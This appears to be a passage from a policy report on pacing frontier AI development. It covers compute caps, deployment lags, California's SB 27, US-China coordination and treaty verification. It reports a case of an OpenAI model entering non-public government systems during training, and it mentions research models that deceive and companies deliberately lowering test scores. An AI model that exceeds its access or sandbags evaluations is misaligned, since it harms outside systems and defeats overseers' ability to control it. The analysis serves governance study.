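| Spending stays at its last yearly level, but chips get better | 3.2-fold | 29-fold |
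| Nobody installs new AI chips | none | 9-fold |

Even in the top row, better algorithms add more than new chips do. Someone who opposes a pause because of new chips should therefore worry at least as much about a pause that lets algorithm research continue.

If the same trends continue, companies will have 56 times as much effective compute after two years with or without a ban. Without one, they would already have used it to build a series of models, each a little stronger than the last. The ban prevents those intermediate models, which is a serious loss for someone who expects to learn from weaker systems, as Christiano does. MIRI doubts that the lessons would carry over to a superintelligent AI, so on its view the world loses little and gains two years of safety work.

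The argument also wrongly treats hardware growth as independent of AI progress, since stronger models are much of the reason that companies buy chips. Epoch AI credits OpenAI with starting the boom in 2022 with ChatGPT. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Early development attracted the money for a far larger stock of hardware, whereas OpenAI's reasoning suggested it would use up a fixed surplus. If nobody could train a stronger model, investors might hesitate to spend nearly $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure. They would probably not stop altogether, since existing models earn a lot of money, so the middle row of the table seems more likely than the top one.

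Governments could also lift a ban in stages. If companies were allowed to increase the effective compute of their largest models at most fourfold every six months, they would take about three stages, or a year and a half, to use up a 56-fold surplus. Evaluators could test the models at each stage. Governments would find this limit politically hard to enforce, because the chips would already be available and every company would fear that another would skip a stage.

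A better objection is that a long pause becomes harder to enforce. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would make algorithmic discoveries public and rely on monitoring every cluster of chips large enough to use them dangerously. After reading McCandlish's figures, backslashN worried that much smaller clusters might already be enough. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% utilization, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 32,000 of them three months. Companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, so such a run would need about one in every 600. If algorithmic progress cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year, about 3,600 chips would be enough two years later.

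In reply, the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the danger depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods would cut this to a third, still 10^26. A third commenter concluded only that covert projects would be easier than Plan A assumed, so a pause could not last as long. That seems right, at least if algorithms keep improving. It is a reason to limit research as well as training and to use the early years of a pause well, but it doesn't make going ahead at full speed any safer.

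Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that capping the compute used for capabilities research could delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Under their proposal, companies would use the freed chips to serve customers and for safety research. A company that broke the rule could return those chips to capabilities research almost at once, so inspectors would have to notice within days.

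### What companies still lack when the signal comes

Whether faster hardware shortens the warning depends largely on what companies still need, after the first signal, to reach the point of no return. If they need only a better method, the chips they have already installed determine how sharply progress jumps when they find it. Rapid hardware growth in earlier years then leaves less time to react. Growth after the signal makes little difference, so a government that responded by stopping new data centres would gain little time.

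If a company lacks chips, the time depends on how fast it can get them. Suppose it needs ten times its present compute before AI can run its research. At 2.5-fold growth a year, that takes two and a half years. At 5-fold growth, it takes 17 months. If the company can only replace old chips with better ones at the same cost, it takes nearly six years. Faster hardware shortens the warning here, but even at the 5-fold rate, the 13-month law takes effect four months before the company has enough compute. If the company could rent all the extra compute from competitors, a single contract could eliminate those four months.

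Faster hardware does less harm when developers use it as it arrives, because they then tend to reach each new capability when it is still barely affordable, and the first copies are few and expensive. The same number of chips would leave much less warning if they had built up over several years in data centres used for other purposes, and somebody then found a way to use them all for AI research.

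## Rules that would slow AI's work on its successors

A company that trains a stronger model can use it to help develop the next one the same day. Most proposals for slowing an intelligence explosion interfere with that step. A rule can make the company wait before using the new model for research, limit the chips it uses for research, cap how far capabilities may rise in a given period, or let a government stop a particular training run. Which rule slows progress most depends largely on how fast AI is already improving itself.

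### Amodei's outline and Anthropic's trial

Amodei's second essay, published in November 2026, outlines a US law with five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or start to use it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test and audit the models.
3. Embedded evaluators check the companies' safety practices from inside.
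4. A speed limit prevents "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build one successor after another without human intervention or understanding.
5. The law paces the frontier of AI as a whole.

Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a release, a training run or the internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk to the public, provided officials follow a well-defined procedure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with two further conditions in the outline: states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and a company that obeys the rules should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness.

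The speed limit would require a company to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Companies have used AI for years to filter data and speed up calculations on their chips. Amodei wants a principled line between such routine work and full recursive self-improvement.

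Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and delayed one first-stage training run by six weeks. The AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to estimate the effects of both steps. Lifland reports that if Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout, AI research would be fully automated about two weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Postponing the training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland suspects this estimate is slightly too low. Other research continues during those six weeks, so the postponed run can probably include what researchers find in the meantime.

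These gains are small, but Lifland also values the practice that a short wait would give companies. A company that has already tried one should need less time to adopt a longer wait.

### Ten generations

Suppose each generation of AI takes 90 days to develop the next, and all research stops during a wait. Ten generations then take 900 days without a rule, 1,040 with a 14-day wait and 1,500 with a 60-day wait. The table compares this with a case where each generation takes only 10 days.

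| Length of one loop | No rule | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 900 days | 1,040 days | 1,500 days |
| 10 days | 100 days | 240 days | 700 days |

The 60-day wait adds 600 days in both rows, so ten generations take 1.7 times as long on the slow loop and seven times as long on the fast one. A wait therefore matters most when the loop is fast, which is also when institutions have the least time. In the 13 months a legislature spent on a law, a company with a 10-day loop could complete far more than ten generations without the wait, but only five with it.

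But the company can continue its research during a wait by using older models that have already completed their own waits. Suppose each generation does research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. In a 60-day wait, the previous model does the work the new one would have done in 40 days, so the company loses only 20 days.

| Length of one loop | No rule | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
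| 90 days | 900 days | 947 days | 1,100 days |
| 10 days | 100 days | 147 days | 255 days |

On the fast loop, the 60-day wait keeps the company from using its two or three newest models at any one time. The older models are slower, but each loop still takes only about 25 days instead of 70. The wait slows the fast loop by a factor of about 2.6, compared with 1.2 for the slow loop, but it adds far less time than the first table suggests. For the same reason, Häggström's total of 84 days for six 14-day waits is probably too generous to Anthropic. Older models lose their value faster when each generation is a bigger improvement. If each were three times as fast as the last, the 60-day wait would add 400 days to the slow loop instead of 200.

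Companies could also make fewer, larger jumps. If research did stop during each wait, ten 10-day generations with 60-day waits would take 700 days. A company that made the same progress in five double-sized steps would wait only five times and finish in about 400 days. In practice it would take slightly longer, because it would do the second half of each step without help from the model it skipped. Evaluators would also have fewer intermediate models to learn from before the strongest one arrived.

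### Fewer chips for research

A cap on research compute limits the share of a company's chips that can be used to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean illustrate this with a company that spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. Under the cap in their example, capabilities research falls to 19% and serving customers rises to 51%. The shares for classifiers that screen for misuse and for research that doesn't advance capabilities each rise from 4% to 11%.

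The formula Tadepalli borrowed from Greenblatt gives a rough idea of the effect. If people do all the labour, cutting research compute from 64% to 19% makes each step of software progress take about 1.7 times as long. If AI does all the labour and runs on the same capped chips, the company also loses 70% of its researchers, and each step takes about 3.4 times as long.

So the cap becomes stronger as AI takes over the research, but it multiplies the length of a loop, whereas a wait sets a minimum age for the models that do the work. On the 90-day loop with human labour, ten generations would take about 1,550 days under this cap, compared with 1,100 under the 60-day wait if older models keep working. On the 10-day loop with AI labour, they would take about 340 days under the cap and 255 under the wait. If the loop shrank to one day, they would take about 34 days under the cap and roughly 100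 under the wait. The cap therefore causes more delay early on, but the wait causes more once AI runs the research very fast.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, reach a similar conclusion. A deployment lag is their general term for a waiting period. They consider caps about as good as lags or slightly better, and if politics were no obstacle they would combine the two. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, to whom they are responding, prefers blocking the internal use of new models to moving compute.

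The AI Futures Project's own estimates favour the cap more clearly. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would cause a year's delay, while the group estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait from the same month would delay fully automated AI research by about two months. These estimates come from people who work together, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Tadepalli gives a separate reason to restrict research compute, which he thinks explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration.

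### California's SB 27

On 7 December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which combines a cap with a lag. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain its terms in detail in *Analyzing SB 27*. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project, but they list many weaknesses.

The strictest rules apply to a "very large frontier developer", defined as a company that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development, including staff pay, in the past 12 months and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. Becker expects the bill to apply to the five fastest-moving companies, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), though he did not name them.

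These companies could spend only a set percentage of their compute on frontier research, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents. The lag would begin when a company last changed a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. During the lag, the company could train and test the model, sell access to it, or use it for safety and security. The company could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use its output to materially improve the design or training of frontier models. The bill does not yet specify the percentage or the length of the lag.

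| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 December 2026 | Becker introduces the bill |
| 4 January 2027 | The legislative session begins in earnest |
| 1 April 2027 | The cap and the lag start |
| July 2027 | The state's Office of Emergency Services can impose further limits |
| 1 October 2028 | Outside verification of the companies' reports becomes compulsory |

Lawmakers have not yet voted on the bill. White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* describes it as part of a group of bills that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supports. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, both favour new AI rules, but that does not commit either of them to signing this bill. Lawmakers also have a stricter alternative, which KTVU's *California senators introduce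 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes as a package with a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and plans for emergency shutdowns.

If the bill passed on schedule, its main limits would take effect 115 days after its introduction, sooner than the 13 months in the waiting-period example. That might still be too late. One member of the AI Futures Project has a median forecast of May 2027 for an AI system that fully automates AI research, and the others expect it later that year.

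Companies would have to publish monthly reports on how they use their compute, but outside verification would become compulsory only 18 months after the cap starts, almost 22 months after the bill's introduction. Until then, the state could not audit companies itself. Companies that obey voluntarily would slow down sooner, and the attorney general could sue any that he knew had broken the law, but he would have to rely mostly on the companies' own figures or on staff who reported a violation.

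The penalties may also be too small. For each violation and each day, a company could be fined up to the greater of $1 million or a percentage of its worldwide annual revenue. The bill leaves this percentage blank as well. At $1 million a day, a year of violations would cost $365 million, which is little for a company that spends nearly $10 billion on compute in a quarter.

### The August options and limits on capability

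The AI Futures Project had published a broader list in August. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, propose four options, and would generally start with the simplest:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies stop improving their most capable models, including internal ones. The government could enforce this by requiring them to spend all their compute on serving outside customers.
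- **Minimum shares of compute.** For example, at least 70% goes to outside customers and 25% to safety research that the company publishes, which leaves at most 5% for everything else.
- **A limit on the models that do research.** Companies may automate research only with models that finished training at least nine months or so earlier.
- **A limit on risk.** Outside assessors estimate the danger, and companies have to keep it below a set level, such as a 1% risk of existential catastrophe a month.

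They think the US government could already impose pacing with little preparation, though preparation would make it cheaper and more effective. In August they recommended either minimum shares or the limit on models that do research. By December they thought a compute cap and a lag worked well together.

The risk limit is their preferred option in the long run because it addresses the danger directly. A company could continue at full speed when it had strong evidence of safety, and it might accept a much less efficient method if that method was safer. But a limit of 1% a month, their example, would allow a total risk of about 11% over a year and 30% over three years. Keeping the total very small would require assessors who could tell a monthly risk of 0.01% from one of 0.1%, which nobody can do yet.

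A government could instead limit how much capability may rise in each period. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a limit of 3.5 points a quarter would keep leading companies at roughly that pace even if AI could double their speed. It would work whether the improvement came from chips, data or better algorithms. From July 2027, SB 27 would let the Office of Emergency Services directly restrict the rate of progress. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the bill as potentially allowing absolute limits on capability too.

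However, companies now want high test scores, whereas under a capability limit they would gain time by scoring low. They could stop training a model on the kinds of problems in the tests, or give it poor tools during the test. Regulators could keep some tests secret, as Lifland and his co-authors suggest, and compare the results with what customers and staff achieve with the same model.

The power to block a training run is better suited to stopping one dangerous model than to slowing AI's work on its successors. Anthropic's six-week delay had almost no effect in the AI Futures Project's model because research continued during the delay. Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain capability levels unless safety and security improve to match. Lifland supports giving the government this power but expects disputes over whether the improvements are good enough, because the science of risk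 assessment is so weak. A compute cap avoids that dispute because it applies however safe a company's models are.

### What counts as a new model, and as research

Companies change their models all the time, so a waiting period needs a rule for which changes trigger it. Amodei's wording covers models with significantly greater capabilities. If "significantly" meant five points on the index, a company could improve its models by four points at a time and never have to wait. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each version with the last one that completed a wait, instead of with its immediate predecessor.

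SB 27 avoids the problem by restarting the lag after any change to the weights. But this gives companies a reason to save improvements for one large update, and it could discourage small safety fixes. If a company found that the model doing its research sometimes deceived people, correcting the weights would mean giving up the model until the lag ended.

Research is also hard to separate from ordinary product work. An engineer who makes a model cheaper to run helps customers, but also lets the company run more AI researchers on the same chips. Even the work that Amodei calls mundane may matter a great deal. If Patel and Han are right that better data is one of the main sources of recent improvement, a waiting period that exempted AI-written data-filtering code would not cover that source.

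Under SB 27, a customer such as a startup could use a large developer's newest model for AI research without any lag, and the work would not count towards the developer's cap. Lifland and Halstead's group worries that the results would get back to the developer. The state could close this gap by extending the lag to customers who do AI research, but the developer would then have to monitor what its customers use the model for.

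For safety research, the August proposal would have auditors check only that the company published the code and results, with limited exceptions, so they wouldn't have to judge what each project is for. A company could still call capabilities research "safety", but its competitors would benefit from the published work.

### Counting chips

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even a waiting period needs audited accounts of how a company uses its chips. Otherwise the company could show inspectors an official research cluster where everyone uses an older model, while running the forbidden model on chips that nobody monitors.

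In Larsen and Dean's scheme, companies would log every job on their chips, including the hours used, the type of chip, the model, and the person or account that started it. Auditors would check the records. The basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown if companies have strong reasons to cheat, but Larsen and Dean think additional measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company with a 15% cap on research might report 15% but use 21%, or 1.4 times its allowance, which would weaken the cap without making it useless.

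SB 27 uses a cruder measure, the number of operations, and lets each developer choose how to count them. Suppose a chip can do four times as many operations a second with shorter, less precise numbers. If a company used half its chips to serve customers with the short numbers and half to do research with the long ones, research would account for only 20% of the operations. Counting hours on each chip, with more weight for more powerful chips, would put research's share at 50%.

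### When a threshold goes out of date

Laws often use training compute to define which models they cover, because compute is easier to measure than danger. California's existing AI safety law, SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Regulatory Oversight, *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements*, 2025). According to McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below the compute threshold.

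The new bills use 10^25. If better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability 3-fold a year, this tenfold reduction offsets about two years of progress. At 16-fold a year, the lower of MIRI's estimates for recent models, it offsets only ten months. Depending on which rate is right, legislators would have to revise the number every other year or more than once a year.

The threshold in SB 27 could cause problems sooner, because models below it are also exempt from the lag. Lifland, Halstead and their co-authors think a new model trained with slightly less than 10^25 operations can probably already beat the older, larger models that a lag of several months would allow. A company could train such a model for its research and use it immediately. The model might escape the compute cap in the same way. If so, the bill would push companies towards small research models without slowing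 the companies much.

They recommend removing or revising the exemption. A company would then have to apply the lag to every model it used for frontier research, regardless of size. The $1 billion test could still spare small firms, but it would need to count all spending on AI research. It now counts only spending on models above 10^25 operations, so the law might no longer cover a company that moved its work to smaller models.

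### Who gains and who loses

Some critics regard rules for the largest developers as regulatory capture, in which established companies shape regulation to protect themselves from competitors. Mowshowitz answers that SB 27 puts its meaningful restrictions only on frontier companies, so it would disadvantage OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A startup that spent less than $1 billion a year on frontier research would face neither the cap nor the lag.

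This answer works well for startups, but less well for competition among the large companies. Suppose the leader spends 50% of its compute on research, and a challenger with fewer customers spends 80% to catch up. A cap of 20% leaves the leader with two fifths of its former research compute and the challenger with only a quarter. A wait treats the two more equally, though it also makes overtaking quickly harder for everyone. Foreign competitors would not have to obey these rules, though Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the US advantage over China in AI compute at about nine to one.

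Slower progress would also delay benefits, such as new medical treatments. A cap that moves chips to serving customers would partly make up for this, because people could use existing models much more. In Larsen and Dean's example, the compute for serving customers rises 2.7-fold. Treatments that only a stronger model could find would still be delayed.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether companies should take chips for safety research from customers rather than from capabilities research. In Gan's model, this reduces services to customers but does not delay new capabilities. Moving many chips from customers to safety research early on lowers the probability of a catastrophe to 51% if it would be 75% at full speed, and to 14% if it would be 25%. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts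 capabilities research.

On these figures, cutting capabilities research as well adds almost no benefit. But Gan compares only rules that keep customers' losses within a fixed budget, and assumes that more compute for safety research reliably reduces the danger. If alignment also depends on slow experiments, human understanding or time with each new model, extra chips would help less and slowing down would help more. The starting probabilities are also assumptions, and a 51% chance of catastrophe gives little reason to proceed at full speed.

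A government that can decide how fast each company progresses could abuse that power, for example by approving a favoured company's models and finding fault with everyone else's. The August proposal acknowledges that the risk limit is the option most open to such abuse, because it depends on subjective judgments. A fixed percentage or number of days leaves officials much less discretion, and competitors can easily see whether it applies to everyone.

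SB 27 is less rigid than that because the Office of Emergency Services would review the cap and the lag every quarter. This helps when AI changes faster than the legislature can act, but it also gives officials more discretion. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the office would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options before it acted. Mowshowitz writes that he would not have endorsed such a bill a year ago, for fear that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He now supports it because he thinks full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away.

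## Whether rival companies and states could agree to slow down

A US law can restrain companies in the United States, and a company can choose to wait, but everyone else can carry on. So under most plans for slowing an intelligence explosion, rivals that distrust each other would eventually have to agree to slow down together, and do so early enough for it to help.

### Why rivals race when both would rather not

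Suppose two rival companies or states, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers in the table are invented. Higher numbers are better, and A's result comes first.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both do best if both slow down. But A gets nothing if it slows down alone, and at least 2 if it races. On these numbers, A should slow down only if it thinks the chance that B will too is better than two in three. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If winning the race alone were worth 5 instead of 3, each would do better by racing whatever the other did, and both would end up with 2. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which is what Axios called the AI companies' position.

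Verification changes the result in both versions. Suppose inspectors have a 75% chance of catching a cheat early enough for the other side to start racing again, in which case both sides get 2. Slowing down while the other side cheats is then worth 1.5 on average instead of 0, and cheating is worth less. Slowing down is now A's better choice if there is more than a 22% chance that B will comply, or 29% if winning alone is worth 5.

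If A had a large enough lead to slow down alone and stay ahead, that outcome might be worth 2.5 to A. In the first version of the game, slowing down would then be A's better choice whatever B did, at least until B caught up.

A shared view of the danger could remove the temptation to race. If both sides believed that any race would end with an AI nobody controls, they would have no reason to prefer winning to losing and would give up nothing by slowing down. But each side would also have to be sure that the other really believes this and isn't just saying so to make its rival slow down.

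A faster explosion makes agreement harder because the same lead gives a larger advantage. Suppose A is four months ahead of its rival B when A's AI takes over the research and speeds it up tenfold. By the time B reaches that point, A has made as much progress as it would have made in 40 months at the old pace. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one this way. Inspectors would also have less time. If a secret project needs three months to get decisively ahead and inspectors need four to confirm a violation, even accurate inspectors would be too late. At Anthropic, which had invited METR in, 113 days passed before outsiders learned that its models might have crossed the company's threshold.

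Real races have more than two players. If five developers are each independently 90% likely to comply, the chance that all five do is 59%, which is less than A needed in the first game. But real rivals make the choice many times. A company that tries a 14-day wait risks little and can see what the others do before it tries a longer one.

### How far ahead the United States is

The best recent estimate of the American lead over China is about four months, from Edwards and Emberson's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026). This estimate is indirect, because it is based on the gap between the best open models, which are Chinese, and the best closed models, which are American. Companies in both countries may also have stronger models that they haven't released.

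The gap in hardware is much larger. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China. If that is right and China's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, China would need about 2.4 years to reach today's American level. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks China's own chip industry is "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

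A four-month lead is enough for a short slowdown but not a long one. If Chinese companies didn't slow down, the two-month delay that the AI Futures Project expects from a 60-to-90-day wait would use up half the lead, and the many years that Lifland wants would far exceed it.

However, Chinese companies would probably slow down somewhat, because part of their progress comes from copying. One way to copy is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026, The Next Web reported that US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), a US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap between American and Chinese AI has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor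 among several.

Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would slow China too, because its companies would have weaker models to distill, and worse algorithms and models to steal. The size of the effect depends on how much they rely on copying. Suppose a rival has been staying four months behind the leader, and the leader then halves its pace. If the rival makes all its progress by itself, it catches up in eight months. If it makes only 60% of its progress by itself at first, and has less to copy as the gap closes, it needs about 16 months. Heavy reliance on copying could therefore double the time the leader can go slowly before the rival catches up. After that, the leader's restraint no longer slows the rival.

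The effect also depends on how the slowdown works. Under California's SB 27, a foreign company could buy access to a new model and start distilling it immediately, while its developer still had to wait before using it for research. A compute cap that moves chips from research to customers has a similar problem. To prevent this, companies would have to detect and block customers copying their models, or keep their newest models off the market.

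US export controls are meant to protect the country's lead in hardware. The most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy with a licence is the H200, which AsiaOne describes as second-tier. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened the rules further, including for data centres abroad where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Amodei wants the United States to keep export controls while it seeks coordination with China on safety.

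These aims partly conflict. A larger lead makes it safer for American companies to slow down, but a government that expects to be kept behind has less reason to accept an agreement that freezes everyone's position. Bessent also said Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s, as China tries to develop its own chips. Outsiders can count the chips Nvidia sells to China much more easily than the chips China makes itself.

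### The accord and the hotline

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI of any kind. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

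1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment, and keep the models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. A committee of independent board members oversees the whole system and receives the reports.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei said it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later.

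The accord has done little so far to slow the race. None of its four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, and a company that ignores them faces no penalty. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That is a reason to doubt that companies will police themselves. But the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and outside auditors who already have access could later check whether companies were keeping to a limit on the speed of development. To agree on such a limit, the companies would probably need the government's approval, because competitors who jointly hold back a product can break US antitrust law.

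A few days earlier, at a summit in Washington, the United States and China had agreed on something narrower. Both governments confirmed that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Some people compare the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", but *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that nobody had made clear which incidents would be serious enough to report. In mid-November the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

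Those details matter because an accident could look like an attack. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, a model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service. If it had entered a Chinese military network instead, officials in Beijing might have had only hours to decide what it meant. A hotline could have helped them, but only if someone at OpenAI had noticed the intrusion, told Washington and persuaded officials there to call. EconoTimes also cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries still lack shared criteria for when to notify each other and a common understanding of how to respond.

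The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that a human must always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. That might prevent some disasters, but it does not limit AI research. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep the US lead.

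The channel could do more if the two governments used it for routine information as well as emergencies. Chan and colleagues suggest that states share information about incidents and develop norms for reporting early-warning indicators. If each side regularly told the other how much of its AI research was automated, both would have some practice before they had to negotiate limits. Neither could rely on the figures without a way to check them.

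### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published a much more ambitious proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. It aims to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The plan is written as a scenario and depends on a system of AI regulation that the United States and China run together, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. In the scenario, a series of alarming new models convinces the US government that it cannot control events while the race continues, but its analysts warn that China would not stop if the United States slowed down alone.

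The two countries then ban runaway intelligence explosions and check each other's compliance. *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes the bargain as one about compute. Under the bargain, AI research becomes transparent, many companies and countries catch up to near the frontier, and no state can safely break the deal by using a large cluster of chips for a sudden superintelligence project. In the game, this makes winning alone worth less. A cheater would have little head start, because everyone has the same methods, and would progress slowly without a large cluster.

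Even with this slowdown, change would be very fast by historical standards. The economy would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. At that rate, output would more than double in the 13 months that the law in the waiting-period example took.

Under the plan, the United States would give up its lead, which few American politicians would find easy to defend. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* also objects that the plan does nothing to stop or slow research that might find dangerous new methods, whereas nuclear weapons experts face strict limits on what they may publish. This is probably the plan's weakest point, because a secret project could use published improvements to manage with fewer chips. But openness would at least let inspectors know how many chips the best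 methods required, which they would have to guess if most of the research were secret.

### A treaty to stop before superintelligence

The main alternative, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan S, is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at MIRI. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt development of more dangerous AI until someone could show how to build it safely. People would keep using existing systems in the meantime.

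The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 operations, a hundred times that limit. States would also have to declare clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s and let inspectors monitor them. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest exempt from these rules, would take about five years to complete a run of 10^24 operations at 40% utilization.

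Better algorithms would undermine these numbers. If the compute needed for a given capability fell 3-fold a year, then after five years the same small cluster could match today's 10^24-operation run in about a week. The draft therefore also prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. This closes the gap in Plan A, but states would have to police research as well as hardware. A few people with laptops can work out a better training method, and a ban broad enough to stop them would also prohibit a lot of harmless computer science. Testing the method at full size would still take chips, so the two rules support each other.

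The draft concedes that its treaty would give up beneficial capabilities and the US lead, could leak secrets through inspections, would cost industry and financial markets a lot, and would create some risk of authoritarian abuse, but it considers the race worse. Another objection is that a worldwide halt would eventually break down and leave everyone back at the start. Whether that's a good reason to reject a halt depends on what people do in the meantime. If ten years of alignment research produced a reliable method, the halt would have been worth it even if it then collapsed. If researchers could learn little from the weaker models they were still allowed to use, the ten years would have added little safety.

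Plan A and the treaty need nearly the same inspectors, since both restrict large clusters. A government unsure which it prefers could start building the inspection system now.

### Threats of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence that needs much less trust. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that a state would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, perhaps starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and eventually bombing the data centres. If every state expected this, none would make such a bid. They call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

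In the payoff table, the threat lowers the value of racing alone, much as verification does. It also allows a faster response than any treaty, because a state that had prepared a cyberattack could launch it within hours of deciding to, without waiting for inspectors to agree or a legislature to vote.

The decision itself would be much harder. A nuclear missile launch is easy to recognise, but an intelligence explosion driven by software could begin in a data centre that looked unchanged from outside. A state with no inspectors inside would have to act on stolen reports or wait until it was too late. The faster it expected the explosion to be, the earlier it would be tempted to strike. A false alarm could then start a war between nuclear powers.

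Sabotage might not achieve much either. An attack could destroy chips, but copies of the model and knowledge of the methods would survive elsewhere, and the state under attack would have a strong reason to hide its next project underground. Nuclear deterrence works partly because neither side can prevent retaliation, but a state that completed an intelligence explosion in secret might be able to defend itself against everyone.

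The threat of sabotage may be more useful for enforcing an agreement than as a substitute for one. A treaty needs some penalty for cheating, and a cheat might fear losing its data centres more than trade sanctions. The agreement's inspections would also make a false alarm less likely. Chan and colleagues suggest that countries clarify whether and how they would deter a rival from scaling up automated AI research, since a red line can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it.

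### How inspectors could check the chips

*Verifying international agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how a country uses thousands of advanced chips without exposing its secrets. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, such as protected whistleblowers. Each can fail, but a cheating state would have to defeat several at once. If three methods each had a 40% chance of catching a violation and failed independently, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 78%, slightly better than the 75% in the game.

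Inspectors need to know what the chips are doing as well as how many there are. A device attached to the chips could measure how much data passes between them, since training a large model usually involves far more of this traffic than serving customers. It would be harder to tell AI agents doing research from agents working for a customer, because both run a finished model. Inspectors might have to check samples of the agents' work.

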